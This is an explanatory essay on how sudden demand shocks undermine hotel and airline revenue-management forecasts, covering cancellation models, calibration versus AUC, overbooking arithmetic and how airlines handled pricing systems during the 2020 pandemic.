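# Sudden Shocks to Demand Forecasts and How Models Should Warn Their Operators

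## How demand forecasts set prices, and what makes a shock unfamiliar

A demand forecast is an estimate of how many customers will want a product at a given time and price. Hotels and airlines use these forecasts to set prices, shops use them to order stock, and power grid operators use them to schedule generation. Forecasting models estimate future demand from past demand, which works as long as the two are similar. A demand shock is a sudden change in customers' behaviour that the model did not predict. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a very large one, but Gatti Pinheiro, Fiig and colleagues (2022), in *Demand change detection in airline revenue management*, point out that special events and changes in competition frequently cause smaller ones. When a shock comes, the system's operators need to know that its forecasts are no longer reliable, preferably before many prices have been based on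 them.

Revenue management, the practice of steering demand through prices and availability, began in the airlines in the late 1970s and spread to hotels and other businesses in the 1990s. It suits firms with a fixed number of places to sell. Strauss and Frische, in *Operational Research* (2023), give the examples of restaurant tables, hotel rooms, rental cars and airline seats, where fixed costs are high and one more guest costs little, so a firm that maximises revenue comes close to maximising profit. *Dual-Temporal LSTM with Hybrid Attention for Airline Passenger Load Factor Forecasting* (2026) puts airlines' net profit in 2025 at about $2.60 per passenger, which leaves little room for mispriced seats. A revenue management system is software that forecasts demand and uses the forecast to set prices or availability. An analyst watches the system and may correct it.

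### One hotel night, from booking record to price and back

Sierag, van der Rest and colleagues (2016), in *A Call for Exploratory Data Analysis in Revenue Management Forecasting*, studied five years of records from a 34-room hotel in the Dutch countryside. Each row records one room reservation, with the time of booking, arrival and departure dates, room type, price, number of guests and any cancellation date. In the paper's sample row, a business guest booked a €140 room in April 2007 for the night of 14 February 2008 and cancelled eight days before arrival. A night's booking curve is the running total of its bookings as the date approaches. Lead time, the time between booking and stay, averaged 37 days for arrivals from Monday to Thursday and 29 days for Fridays and Saturdays.

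*Dynamic pricing with demand disaggregation for hotel revenue management* (Bandalouski, Egorova and colleagues, 2021) describes a pricing procedure for small hotels that uses such rows. The procedure sorts past stays into 120 categories by season, part of the week, length of stay, lead time and tariff, and counts the guests who checked in. It extends recent counts forward to forecast nights up to three months away, but starts from the same day last year for later nights, so an October forecast for 14 February would be based on the previous February.

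The procedure uses the demand forecast to set the price. It assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, estimates the slope from past prices, and picks the price that brings in the most revenue. Suppose each €1 increase in price reduces demand by a quarter of a booking and the forecast is 25 rooms at €120. Demand at price *p* is then 55 − *p*/4, revenue is *p*(55 − *p*/4), and the best price is €110. If the forecast had been 35 rooms at €120, the best price would have been €130. The system repeats the forecast and the pricing after every booking request.

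Airlines more often keep several fares and open or close the cheaper ones. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (Eren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) restates the oldest rule for this, Littlewood's rule. Under it, an airline sells a seat at the low fare only if that fare is at least the high fare multiplied by the probability that a high-fare passenger will take the seat later. That probability comes from the demand forecast. With fares of €300 and €120, the €120 fare stays open while the probability is 40% or less.

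Guests at the Dutch hotel cancelled about 21.7% of reservations. If the same share cancelled for the February night, too late to resell the rooms, 43 reservations would bring about 34 guests for the hotel's 34 rooms. Accepting the nine extra reservations is overbooking. A cautious hotel would accept fewer, because it has to find another bed for anyone it turns away and because it can resell rooms cancelled weeks ahead. *Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations* (2022) describes hotel overbooking as mainly a guard against no-shows, the guests who neither cancel nor come. The right number of extra reservations also depends on the hotel and the type of booking. *Bayesian Analysis of Hotel Booking Cancellations* (2025) gives a cancellation rate of 42% for city hotels, and recommends more overbooking for bookings with long lead times, which guests cancel more often. If the hotel accepted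 43 reservations and only 10% cancelled, about 39 guests would arrive for 34 rooms, and if 60% cancelled, half the rooms would be empty.

The bookings made at these prices and limits become the history for the next forecast. That history omits guests who found the cheap rate closed and went elsewhere, so systems try to estimate the missing requests, a step known as unconstraining. Eren and colleagues warn that a forecast error can still grow with each round. If the forecast for full-price demand is too low, the system leaves cheap rates open, guests who would have paid more take them, the records show even fewer full-price sales, and the next forecast falls again.

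### Why new behaviour enters the forecast late

A guest who books in March for August counts as a check-in only in August. A system that estimates its parameters from completed stays must wait until then for the full evidence, although most systems also use the bookings made in the meantime. Amadeus, which supplies software to airlines, explains in *rethinking airline revenue management forecasting* that its forecast ordinarily takes all its components from a year of data on departed flights, then uses live sales to adjust the volume for individual departure dates. Recent sales alone cannot replace the history because estimating seasonal patterns requires at least a full year of observations.

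Hotels use a similar compromise, the pickup method, which adds the number of bookings that usually still come in to those already made. It was among the most accurate methods that Kimes and Weatherford (2003) tested on data from Choice Hotels. If 12 rooms are booked for a night two weeks away and 15 more bookings usually come in, the forecast is 27. If a shock then cuts the existing bookings to 5 and stops new ones, the forecast drops at once, but only to 20, because the 15 is still based on stays completed before the shock.

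Smoothing adds its own delay. Bandalouski and colleagues use a version of exponential smoothing, in which the new estimate of demand equals α times the latest count plus (1 − α) times the old estimate, with a further term for the trend. If α is 0.1 and the trend is ignored, a fall in daily check-ins from 20 to 10 leaves the estimate at about 15 after a week and about 11 after three weeks. The procedure chooses α by minimising the errors on past data. The calmer those data are, the smaller α tends to be, which averages out noise but makes the model slower to react.

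How long the whole adjustment takes depends on the system. *Using data analytics to capture revenue management benefits in turbulent periods* (2016) gives a timescale of months for an airline model built on history. In that paper, Eren and colleagues also say that a forecast can hardly correct itself quickly after a sharp change unless a person intervenes. They work for PROS, which sells pricing software, and were proposing an alternative, but the case for the mechanism does not rest on their claim alone. Forecasts can also be slow to return to normal. Once the unusual nights are complete, they enter the history, and they can distort later forecasts even after customers have gone back to normal, according to Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues in *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019).

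### What can change: the inputs, the relation, or both

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. In the definitions below, *X* stands for the inputs (lead time, weekday, tariff) and *Y* for the outcome (the guest cancels or stays). Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), while the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*). *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) uses these definitions, but *CaDrift* (2026) counts covariate shift as a form of concept drift.

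Suppose 20% of a hotel's bookings have long lead times, and guests cancel 40% of those and 15% of the rest. The overall cancellation rate is 20%. If a contract with a tour operator raises long-lead bookings to 60% of the total, and guests cancel each kind of booking as often as before, the overall rate rises to 30%. This is covariate shift, and a model that uses lead time as an input can still be accurate. If instead the mix stays the same but guests start to cancel 90% of long-lead bookings, the overall rate also rises to 30%, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell the two cases apart. This second case is concept drift, and the model's estimate of cancellations among long-lead bookings is now far too low.

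*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists seasonal fluctuation as a common cause of covariate shift, and outside interventions and regime changes as common causes of concept drift. Real shocks often bring both. Frightened travellers, for example, may book later and also cancel more.

Conditions are out-of-distribution when they are unlike those in the training data. A booking 500 days ahead is out-of-distribution for a model whose longest lead time in training was a year, and a simple range check would catch it. Other changes don't appear in the inputs. On the day after a government closes its border, a reservation for two adults on a Friday in April looks the same as last year's because the table has no column for border status.

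### A full weekend, a trade fair and a closed border

Ordinary demand can produce unusual numbers. In a simulation by Rennie and colleagues, ordinary demand averages 240 requests per departure with a standard deviation of about 15, so it will occasionally produce a departure with 275. When it does, nothing needs fixing. But the simulation also includes disturbed departures that average 270 requests, so a count of 275 could have come from either process.

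A trade fair, by contrast, is a familiar event, and the hotel has probably filled up for one before. But if nobody entered this one in the system, demand will depart systematically from the forecast. Bandalouski and colleagues assumed that their hotel had no special events, past or future. The remedy is mostly the clerical work of entering the date. A model with a column for fairs can handle the fair as a change in its inputs, but without that column the relation between date and demand appears to have changed, so part of what looks like concept drift is missing information.

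The system may have no earlier example of a border closure to copy. Ahlberg, Mirkina and colleagues (2022), in *On the selection of relevant historical demand data for revenue management*, built a forecasting method for ferries that compares the bookings and cancellations of a coming departure with those of past ones and uses the ten closest matches as its guide. It uses ten matches even when none of them is close. The paper mentions the alternative of accepting only past departures that differ from the coming one by no more than a set amount. This could return an empty list, which would show that no past departure was similar enough to use.

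An event with no counterpart in the data is not necessarily surprising. In the National Academies' *Incorporating Shock Events into Aviation Demand Forecasting and Airport Planning* (2024), an event can be a shock without being improbable, provided nobody knows whether or when it will occur. Before COVID-19, aviation had been through SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and MERS in 2012, all on a smaller scale. A system that keeps only a year or two of history has no data from these earlier outbreaks.

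### What a prediction interval can and cannot cover

Most forecasts include, or could include, a measure of their own uncertainty. One such measure is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, a city hotel has 200 reservations for one night, and in calm years guests have cancelled 20% of such reservations, so the forecast is 40 cancellations. If guests cancel independently of one another, the 90% prediction interval runs from about 31 to 49.

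Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. If the hotel makes this forecast for 100 nights and the count falls inside the interval on 90 of them, coverage matches the stated 90%. If the count falls inside on only 70, the intervals are too narrow. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it applies to single bookings too. Among bookings to which the model gives a 20% chance of cancelling, about one in five should cancel. Both measures are averages, so they can hide a complete failure during a shock. If five of the 100 nights fall during a border closure, intervals that contain the count on 90 of the 95 ordinary nights and none of the other five still have 90% coverage.

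The width of a forecast interval comes from the scatter in the data behind it. For example, the method in *Forecasting hotel arrivals and occupancy using Monte Carlo simulation* estimates from a hotel's past how reservations arrive, how often guests cancel or fail to show up, how long they stay and how groups book. It then simulates the process forward many times and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. No number of runs will produce a border closure unless the past contained one or somebody wrote one into the simulation.

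Suppose the border closes and 160 of the 200 guests cancel. The standard deviation of the forecast was about 5.7 cancellations, so the outcome is 21 standard deviations above the forecast. The model gave this outcome a probability of practically zero because it assumed that the guests decide separately. A closure gives them all the same reason to cancel on the same day, so that probability doesn't measure how likely a closure was. A 99% interval hardly helps, since it runs only from about 25 to 55 cancellations. Group bookings break the assumption of separate decisions on a small scale even in calm times. At the Dutch hotel, groups took 66% of the rooms sold in March 2008.

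### Adapt, widen or alert

One response is to let the system adapt by itself, either by giving recent bookings more weight or by shifting all its forecasts when live sales fall short. Eren and colleagues instead drop the demand forecast and compute the value of each remaining seat directly from past bookings. In their simulations, this lost less revenue than the conventional optimum when the assumed level of demand was wrong. But a system that adapts quickly will also react to noise, and it has to readjust if the old behaviour returns, which *CaDrift* calls recurrent drift.

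The system can also keep its central forecast and state more uncertainty around it, but this matters only if the next step in the loop uses that uncertainty. The procedure by Bandalouski and colleagues sets the price from a single forecast number, so a wider interval would not change the price. Littlewood's rule uses a probability, so a wider spread of possible demand changes the number of seats held back.

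The system can instead alert a person. Rennie and colleagues describe airline and railway analysts who already look through booking patterns by hand. When something seems odd, the analysts adjust the reported data, the forecast or the booking limits, largely on intuition. An automatic alert would direct them to the departures that need attention, but they would still have to work out what had happened and what to change. Until they did, the system would keep selling at the old price.

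## Hotel cancellation models before and during the pandemic

A cancellation model estimates the probability that a guest will cancel a booking. Hotels use these estimates to forecast how many guests will arrive and to decide how much to overbook. Much of the research comes from Portugal, where Nuno António built such models for his doctoral thesis. In *Hotel Revenue Management*, António (2019) concluded that hotels could predict individual cancellations accurately even though guests' behaviour changed over time. He and others later tested similar models on bookings from the pandemic.

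### From one booking to an overbooking limit

In *An Automated Machine Learning Based Decision Support System to Predict Hotel Booking*, Antonio, de Almeida and Nunes (2019) describe a system they installed in a Portuguese resort hotel and a city hotel in 2017. Its inputs include the booking's age, sales channel and deposit type, its price relative to similar bookings, and the share of earlier bookings the guest cancelled. The system counts no-shows as cancellations.

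The system uses XGBoost, an algorithm that builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts bookings by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the guest paid in full, and raises or lowers each booking's score. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the algorithm converts the total score into a probability of cancellation. The system then subtracts predicted cancellations from total bookings to get the hotel's net demand. One evening the city hotel was fully booked, but the system had marked four of the guests still to arrive as likely to cancel. Staff accepted two walk-in guests, and two of the four cancelled.

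A hotel can also use the probabilities directly. Suppose it has 200 rooms and 240 bookings, each with a 20% probability of cancellation. It should expect 240 × 0.8 = 192 guests. If guests cancel independently, the number of arrivals follows a binomial distribution. *Overbooking* (Currie, 2017) applies the same distribution to flights. The standard deviation is √(240 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 6.2 guests, and the chance that more than 200 arrive is about 8%. It would be about 2% with 235 bookings and about 24% with 245. A hotel that accepts a 10% risk of turning someone away would stop at 240 bookings.

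### When guests cancel for the same reason

Now suppose an outside event raises every guest's probability of cancelling to 60%. About 96 guests arrive, which is 96 fewer than forecast, or about 15 standard deviations. The hotel would have needed 500 bookings to expect a full house, but without the event, about 400 guests would then have arrived for 200 rooms.

As with the border closure, this outcome looks practically impossible only because the calculation treats guests' decisions as independent. Even travel in pairs makes a difference. In *Airline Overbooking*, a probability exercise from Duke University, an airline sells 324 reservations for 300 seats, and each passenger has a 90% chance of showing up. The chance that more than 300 show up is about 5% if they all decide separately, but about 11% if they always travel in pairs.

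Correlation measures how strongly cancellations go together, from 0 for independent guests to 1 for guests who all cancel or all come. With *n* bookings, a cancellation probability *p* and a correlation ρ between any two bookings, the variance of the number of guests is

*n p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) ρ].

A correlation of 0.05 means that if one guest cancels, the probability that another given guest also cancels rises only from 20% to 24%. But 240 bookings form 28,680 pairs, so these small effects add up, and the factor in square brackets is about 13. The standard deviation rises to about 22, which makes the shortfall of 96 guests only about 4 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that is still very rare but no longer practically impossible.

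Correlation also matters on ordinary nights, because it raises the chance that unusually few guests cancel. With the same bell curve, the chance of more than 200 arrivals rises from 8% to about 35%. To bring it back to 8%, the hotel would have to stop taking bookings at about 215.

However, the hotel can't simply read the correlation from its records. Suppose a common cause raises the cancellation probability from 20% to 60% on one night in 100, and guests otherwise decide independently. Over all nights, the correlation between two bookings is then about 0.01, but in records without such a night it would appear to be zero. Widening the interval around 192 guests is a crude remedy, since the hotel should expect about 192 guests on 99 nights in 100 and about 96 on the other. It would do better to plan for the bad night as a separate scenario, whose probability has to come from outside the booking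 data.

### Test scores and live results

Cancellation models were doing worse in live use than in tests long before the pandemic. Antonio, de Almeida and Nunes (2017), in *Predicting Hotel Bookings Cancellation With a Machine Learning Classification Model*, found that models with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests generalised poorly to future bookings. One reason was leakage, meaning the training data contained information a hotel would not have at the time of the prediction. Staff entered Portugal as the default country and corrected it at check-in. Guests who cancelled never checked in, so most stayed in the records as Portuguese, and the models could use this as a sign of cancellation. The other was distribution shift, as prices and lead times were rising quickly and online agencies were replacing traditional ones.

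The researchers removed country from the models' inputs and rebuilt them. In tests on bookings held back from training, 81% of the bookings marked as likely to cancel at the resort were cancelled, and 87% of those at the city hotel. The researchers then checked the live system on arrivals between 1 June and 16 July 2017, counting a booking as marked if the system had classed it as likely to cancel on at least half of the days it was on the books. Guests cancelled only 25% of the marked bookings at the resort and 32% at the city hotel, not much more than the 21% and 24% among all bookings. The system also missed more than four in five cancellations. The live results were probably worse because the test bookings came from the same months as the training bookings, while the live system had to predict future months.

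By the end of August, the corresponding shares had risen to about 40% and 38%. Staff had contacted some marked guests to keep them from cancelling, which lowered these figures. But even among marked guests whom staff could have contacted but did not, only about 45% cancelled.

The system's effect on cancellations is harder to judge. Contacted guests cancelled far less often than others, and Antonio and colleagues present this as a benefit of the system. But staff chose whom to contact, partly by whether they could reach the guest directly and shared a language, so the contacted guests may have been more likely to come anyway. The experiment also used half of the bookings as a control group and hid their details from the hotels. At the resort, guests cancelled 24.6% of the control bookings and 24.0% of the others. At the city hotel, the rates were 25.4% and 24.9%. Neither difference was statistically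 significant, though staff had contacted only about 5% of the guests whose details they could see.

### A good ranking with the wrong total

Researchers usually judge cancellation models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen cancelled booking higher than a randomly chosen kept one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged.

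Suppose that 80 of the same 240 bookings have long lead times and the model gives each a 40% probability of cancellation, while the other 160 get 10% each. The model predicts 32 + 16 = 48 cancellations, which is correct in calm times, and its AUC is 0.71. After the shock, guests cancel 90% of the long-lead bookings and 45% of the others, which makes 72 + 72 = 144 cancellations. The AUC is still 0.71, because long-lead guests are still more likely to cancel. But the model still predicts 48 cancellations, so the hotel prepares for 192 guests and only 96 arrive.

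A calibration check would reveal this failure. Even the weakest form of calibration, which *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls calibration-in-the-large, requires the average predicted probability to equal the overall rate of the event. Here the average prediction is 20% and the rate is 60%. The paper also lists gradient-boosted trees, which include XGBoost, among the models that tend to be miscalibrated, so a hotel should check calibration in normal times too.

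AUC is still useful for deciding which guests to phone first. For an overbooking limit, the hotel needs the total.

### Four Portuguese hotels in the pandemic

*Navigating uncertainty* (Silvestre, Antonio and Carrasco, 2026) is the most direct test of these models under a shock. It uses data collected in October 2021 on 670,343 bookings at two city hotels in Lisbon and two resorts in the Algarve. Before the pandemic, guests cancelled between about 15% and 40% of bookings, depending on the hotel. Each hotel then had months, including April and May 2020, when every booking was cancelled.

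The researchers used a sliding window, training XGBoost models on two overlapping periods. They trained the first model on about two years of arrivals up to 29 February 2020 and tested it on arrivals up to late November that year. They trained the second on about two years of arrivals up to late November 2020, including nine months of the pandemic, and tested it on arrivals up to August 2021.

| Hotel | Cancelled in first model's training data | Cancelled in its test period | AUC of first model | AUC of second model |
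|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon 1 | 37% | 80% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Lisbon 2 | 45% | 88% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Algarve 1 | 28% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Algarve 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The first model was trained without pandemic data, yet it ranked bookings well at all four hotels while cancellation rates roughly doubled or tripled. At the second Lisbon hotel, its AUC was 0.98 although the cancellation rate had risen from 45% to 88%. Even the ranking results call for some caution, because AUC compares cancelled bookings with kept ones and cannot be calculated for a month in which every booking was cancelled. The AUCs for the whole period therefore partly depend on comparing cancelled bookings from the spring with kept ones from the summer.

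The second model's AUC was 1 to 5 percentage points higher, a gain of "up to 5% points" that is attributed in the study to the pandemic data. But the two models were tested on different periods, and bookings in 2021 may have been easier to rank. The older model was not tested on the same months, so the results don't rule this out.

Silvestre and colleagues also compare both windows with a static model trained on all the earlier data. These gains are much larger, for example from an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 at the second resort. Pandemic data can explain only part of that gain, because the first window contains none and already reached 0.80. The AUCs may also have been calculated differently. The static model's AUCs are within about 0.01 of the figures obtained from the study's other results by classing each booking as cancelled or kept and averaging the success rates for the two groups. The windows'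 AUCs do not match this calculation and appear to use the full ranking of bookings, which usually gives a higher number.

The study's abstract recommends a nine-month training window, as does an earlier conference version, *Predicting Hotel Booking Cancellations During High-Volatility Times* (Silvestre and António, 2025). However, the design chosen in the methods section uses 24 months of training data and nine months of test data. Nine months is also the length of the pandemic period in the second model's training data. The researchers tried training windows of 15, 24 and 36 months, so the study offers no evidence that a hotel should discard all data older than nine months.

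Lead time was still the most important input overall, but its effect changed. For each hotel, the researchers plotted the lead times of cancelled and kept bookings and marked the point beyond which they considered cancellation more likely than not. That point fell from 80 to 52 days at one Lisbon hotel and from 130 to 67 at the other. At the first Lisbon hotel, a guest's history of cancellations also fell from fourth to thirteenth place among the inputs. Silvestre and colleagues interpret these changes as concept drift, since the same kind of booking now had a different chance of cancellation. That is plausible, but they could not separate cancellations by guests who changed their minds from those caused by hotel closures.

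They also suggest using the lead-time threshold as an early warning. But the thresholds at the two resorts barely moved, from 37 to 34 days and from 27 to 26, while cancellations at the second resort tripled. A manager watching only the threshold there would have had almost no warning.

The study reports AUC, accuracy and two other measures of how well the models sort bookings into cancelled and kept, but it does not test calibration, which would mean comparing predicted cancellation rates with actual ones. Because cancellations were rare at the second resort, the researchers gave each cancelled booking about six times the weight of a kept one in training. This helps a model find cancellations, but it also inflates the predicted odds of cancellation about sixfold, so a booking with a true probability of 14% would get a score near 50%. A hotel that added up these scores without correcting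 them would expect far too many cancellations in a normal year. During the pandemic, the same inflation could have brought the total closer to the truth by accident.

### What retraining can do in the first week

The second Algarve model was trained nine months into the pandemic. A hotel in the first week of a shock has much less data on how bookings have changed. One week is about 1% of a two-year training window, so retraining will barely change the model unless it gives recent bookings much more weight.

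The 2017 system gave them more weight and retrained every day. But it learned only from bookings with a known outcome, and for a night two months away, the only known outcomes are cancellations. If 50 of 240 guests cancel in the first week, the training data gain 50 cancelled bookings for that night and none of the other 190, whose outcomes are still unknown. Antonio and colleagues had this problem even without a shock, when early versions predicted that most future guests would cancel. They solved it by removing arrival dates from the inputs and reworking other inputs. A wave of cancellations for future nights would make the imbalance worse, and the model could go from predicting too few cancellations to predicting too many.

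To avoid overreacting, the system also adopted new settings for the algorithm only if they beat the average of the previous seven days and did better on at least four of those days. This rule protects a hotel from reacting to one odd day, but in a real shock it delays any change of settings that needs new evidence. Meanwhile, the system kept retraining with the old settings.

A quicker repair is to correct only the average. In the example with 80 long-lead and 160 other bookings, multiplying every booking's odds of cancellation by about 8 raises the expected number of cancellations from 48 to 144 without changing the ranking. This takes one number instead of a new model. But nobody knows the final cancellation rate in the first week, and the cancellations so far only give a minimum. A manager could still consider several possible rates. At 40%, 60% and 80%, the hotel would receive 144, 96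 and 48 guests, and it would have enough rooms in each case.

Other data can show a change before the outcomes are known. A hotel could set an alarm on its daily count of cancellations, or monitor lead times, where a shift should be visible immediately according to *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026). Either could show the manager that the model is out of date, but not how many guests will eventually come.

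### Shocks since the pandemic

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a cancellation model on a later disruption. Recent work such as Gómez-Talal, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning in Hospitality*, focuses on making predictions accurate and easy to interpret. The war that began on 28 February 2026 with strikes on Iran and Iranian missile attacks on its Gulf neighbours would be a suitable test. CNA's *The impact of the Iran war on Dubai tourism amid travel uncertainty* (2026) cites reports of more than 80,000 cancelled bookings in Dubai in the first week.

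Deposit type would have been a poor predictor of cancellations in those weeks. A guest who cancels a non-refundable booking normally loses the money, so deposit type helps predict who will cancel. But online travel agencies accepted cancellations of non-refundable bookings on the grounds of force majeure, a clause that releases the parties to a contract when extraordinary events prevent them from fulfilling it. The head of one holiday-letting firm complained about this in The National's *UAE hospitality industry fights back amid difficult tourism outlook* (2026), after his occupancy had fallen from 90% to below 20%. What a model had learned about non-refundable bookings in ordinary years no longer applied, although the entries in the deposit column looked the same as before.

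Lead times also shortened, and Gokulan (2026), in *ATM 2026*, described hotels in the Emirates that were still coping with this nearly seven months into the war. CNA reported that many travellers stranded by flight suspensions extended their stays, and that Abu Dhabi instructed hotels to keep guests until they could leave. A model that predicts only whether a guest will cancel would have missed these extended stays and underestimated occupancy.

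## Airline pricing systems in 2020

US airlines carried 6.7% more passengers in February 2020 than a year earlier, but 51% fewer in March and 96% fewer in April, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020). They carried 3.0 million passengers that April, against 76.1 million a year before. The previous monthly low in records going back to 1974 was 14.6 million, so airlines had no comparable month in their historical data. Worldwide, passenger numbers in April were 92% below 2019 levels, according to UN News' *Air travel down 60 per cent* (2021). Over the whole year, passenger numbers fell by 60.1% and departures by 47.1%, according to ICAO's *The World of Air Transport in 2020*, so the average flight carried fewer passengers.

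Much of the public record of what happened inside the pricing systems comes from Laurie Garrow, president of AGIFORS, an association of airline operations researchers. She and others collected accounts that airline staff gave at industry conferences. Those accounts are first-hand but contain few measurements.

### Booking curves lose their meaning

A revenue management system forecasts demand by comparing a flight's current bookings with the booking curves of past flights. Suppose 40% of a route's passengers normally book more than 30 days ahead. If a flight has 40 bookings 30 days before departure, the system forecasts 100 passengers. Now suppose that during the recovery 60 people will fly, but only 10% of them book that early. The system divides the 6 early bookings by 0.4 and forecasts 15 passengers, a quarter of the actual number.

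Sander Stomph, a vice president at KLM, said in October 2020 that the old booking curves were no longer relevant and the machine-learning training data no longer valid. *Airline response to COVID-19* (INFORMS, 2021), which Garrow co-wrote, reports his remarks and puts the booking horizon at around 10 days. Garrow's *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (2022) gives lead times of 80 days at the beginning of the pandemic and 30 days when traffic was far below normal. The 10-day and 30-day figures probably measure different things, but both imply that passengers were booking much later.

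The change was also uneven. Dave Bartels, United's head of pricing, said that demand was close to normal in some markets but down massively in many others. In Aviation Week's *Crisis Changes Airline Booking Trends; Pent-Up Demand Awaits Opportunities To Travel*, he called the historical data "pretty useless" and said that United was doing much more by hand. A single correction factor for the whole network would therefore have been wrong almost everywhere. Demand could also return overnight. Ryanair's daily bookings for the Canary Islands jumped from 2,000 to 28,000 when Britain put the islands back on its "green list".

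### Lower prices without more passengers

Many airline systems control prices through a bid price, the revenue an airline can expect to give up later by selling a seat now. The system offers only fares above the bid price. If it forecasts that a plane will leave half empty, one more sale displaces nobody, so the bid price falls to about zero and the system offers even the cheapest fare. This normally makes sense because low fares attract people who would otherwise stay at home. But suppose only five people will fly, each would pay up to €300, and lower fares would attract nobody else. Selling to them at €120 brings in €600 instead of €1,500.

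Early in the pandemic, Guerrini, McCaleb and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group wrote that pricing systems tend to cut prices when demand declines, which is "fruitless when there is no demand to stimulate". They also warned that price elasticities from earlier years, which estimate how strongly demand responds to price, were misleading. They advised setting criteria for overriding the system. They gave no data from airlines, but the failure they described follows from how the systems work.

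The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), using figures from the data company Cirium, reported that average one-way fares from LaGuardia and Newark to Chicago fell 30% to $106 in the second quarter of 2020, while passenger numbers fell 95%. These figures can't show how many people would have flown at the old fares. The average also drops when business travellers, who usually pay more, stop flying, even if no fare changes.

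Airline executives made some of the fare cuts themselves. Skift's *U.S. Airlines Selling Cheap Flights Far in Advance to Fill Coffers* reports that US airlines first tried to hold prices steady for the summer and beyond, but executives then overruled their systems to sell cheap tickets far ahead. The size of the cuts varied by airline. Skift's *Airlines Tweak Their Pricing Strategies to Adopt New Ways to Boost Revenue* reports that average domestic fares in the second quarter fell only 10% at United and 14% at Delta. Business Insider put American's reduction at 26%.

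Sutherland (2021), a columnist, claims in *Will remote-working strengthen the case for HS2?* that the world's airlines turned off their pricing algorithms and went back to pricing by hand, but he cites no source. *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a set of slides by United Airlines, supports a narrower claim. According to the slides, the response in the early phases, when United had far too many seats, was to "turn off" the forecasts.

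### Bookings that no longer count demand

Airlines were also cancelling flights they had already put on sale. Vinod's *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the December schedules of eight US airlines with the versions they had published in September. The airlines kept about 98% of the September capacity in 2019 but about 56% in 2020, and nearly all of the 2020 reduction came between the October and November versions. Eric Ruhlin of United said in the INFORMS article that the airline left its schedule on sale until it knew how many flights it could operate, then cut it.

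When airlines cut flights in 2020, they had to move passengers to other flights, which could distort demand forecasts. Suppose two flights on the same morning have 50 and 40 bookings, and the airline cancels the second and moves its passengers to the first. The first flight's bookings jump to 90 in a day. A system that mistakes the 40 moved passengers for new customers will raise its forecast and stop selling the cheap fares. Jander, who manages products at the pricing software supplier PROS, warns of this error in *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times*. He also warns of the opposite error, treating zero bookings on a suspended route as zero demand.

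The remaining bookings were also less firm. Nearly all tickets had become refundable, and Pegasus, a Turkish low-cost airline, let passengers make unlimited free changes. United's slides list "wild no-shows" among the first effects of the pandemic. A flight with 90 bookings could carry 90 passengers or far fewer, which made overbooking as hard for airlines as it was for hotels.

### Keeping abnormal months out of the history

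If the lockdown months had been added to the historical data without being marked as unusual, they would have lowered the forecasts for the same months of the next year. The two main published accounts of how to prevent this come from suppliers, who have an interest in showing that their systems coped.

Amadeus froze its history of departed flights at the pre-pandemic state, so the forecast did not change and analysts corrected it by hand. PROS recommended censoring, which means treating certain periods as missing when forecasting. PROS's *COVID Task Force 2* describes how the airline lists the dates, routes and places of sale to exclude in a file, and the system leaves those bookings out of its history.

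An airline using the PROS forecaster had to act quickly because, to save space, the forecaster stores a summary of past bookings instead of the bookings themselves, and it typically commits each update after seven days. An airline that missed this window had to restart the forecaster and regenerate the summaries, which took a long time. PROS suggested that it might be more practical to start censoring immediately and accept some contamination. Its car rental customers used a simpler system that kept all the raw data. They marked the lockdown as a week-long holiday, repeated the entry each week, and could delete the entries and restart overnight if the results were poor.

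Other airlines looked for ways to base their forecasts on a shorter period of history. Many forecast by hand at first. Guerrini and colleagues thought this could not last, because people cannot match software that manages millions of price decisions a day. They advised analysts to concentrate on the flights where a correction would bring in the most money.

Air Canada developed a procedure for deciding when to return to automatic no-show forecasts. It went back to historical data only when the forecasts based on them were consistent and stable, and it planned to do the same for demand, one market at a time. Stability alone is a weak test, because a forecast that never changes is stable even if it is far too high. Comparing the forecasts with recent departures would also show whether they were accurate.

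### Frozen forecasts and fast learners

PROS said its forecaster usually took 8 to 16 weeks to learn a change in demand. US air traffic was still growing in February 2020 and had almost stopped by the end of March, so the system would still have been adjusting after the fall ended. PROS could make it learn faster, but then the low bookings would also have lowered the seasonal pattern for the following year. Slower learning would have protected the pattern only if the lockdown had lasted no more than a few weeks.

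In exponential smoothing, an estimate that adapts faster is also noisier. With α = 0.1 and weekly updates, the estimate takes 22 weeks to absorb 90% of a lasting change. With α = 0.5, it takes four. But random variation in bookings also enters the estimate, multiplied by √(α/(2 − α)). If weekly bookings have a standard deviation of 20, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 5 with α = 0.1 and about 12 with α = 0.5. A pricing system using the faster estimate would therefore change prices in response to ordinary good and bad weeks. It would also treat the effect of each new outbreak as permanent, and United found that every surge was different from the last.

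Freezing avoids that noise by keeping a forecast that everyone knows is wrong, so the error stays constant while analysts correct it. Suppose the frozen forecast is 100 passengers and an analyst cuts it by 80%, to 20. If the system were still learning and had lowered its own forecast to 50, the same correction would give 10, counting part of the fall twice. But during a freeze, analysts must supply all knowledge of the new conditions on every route.

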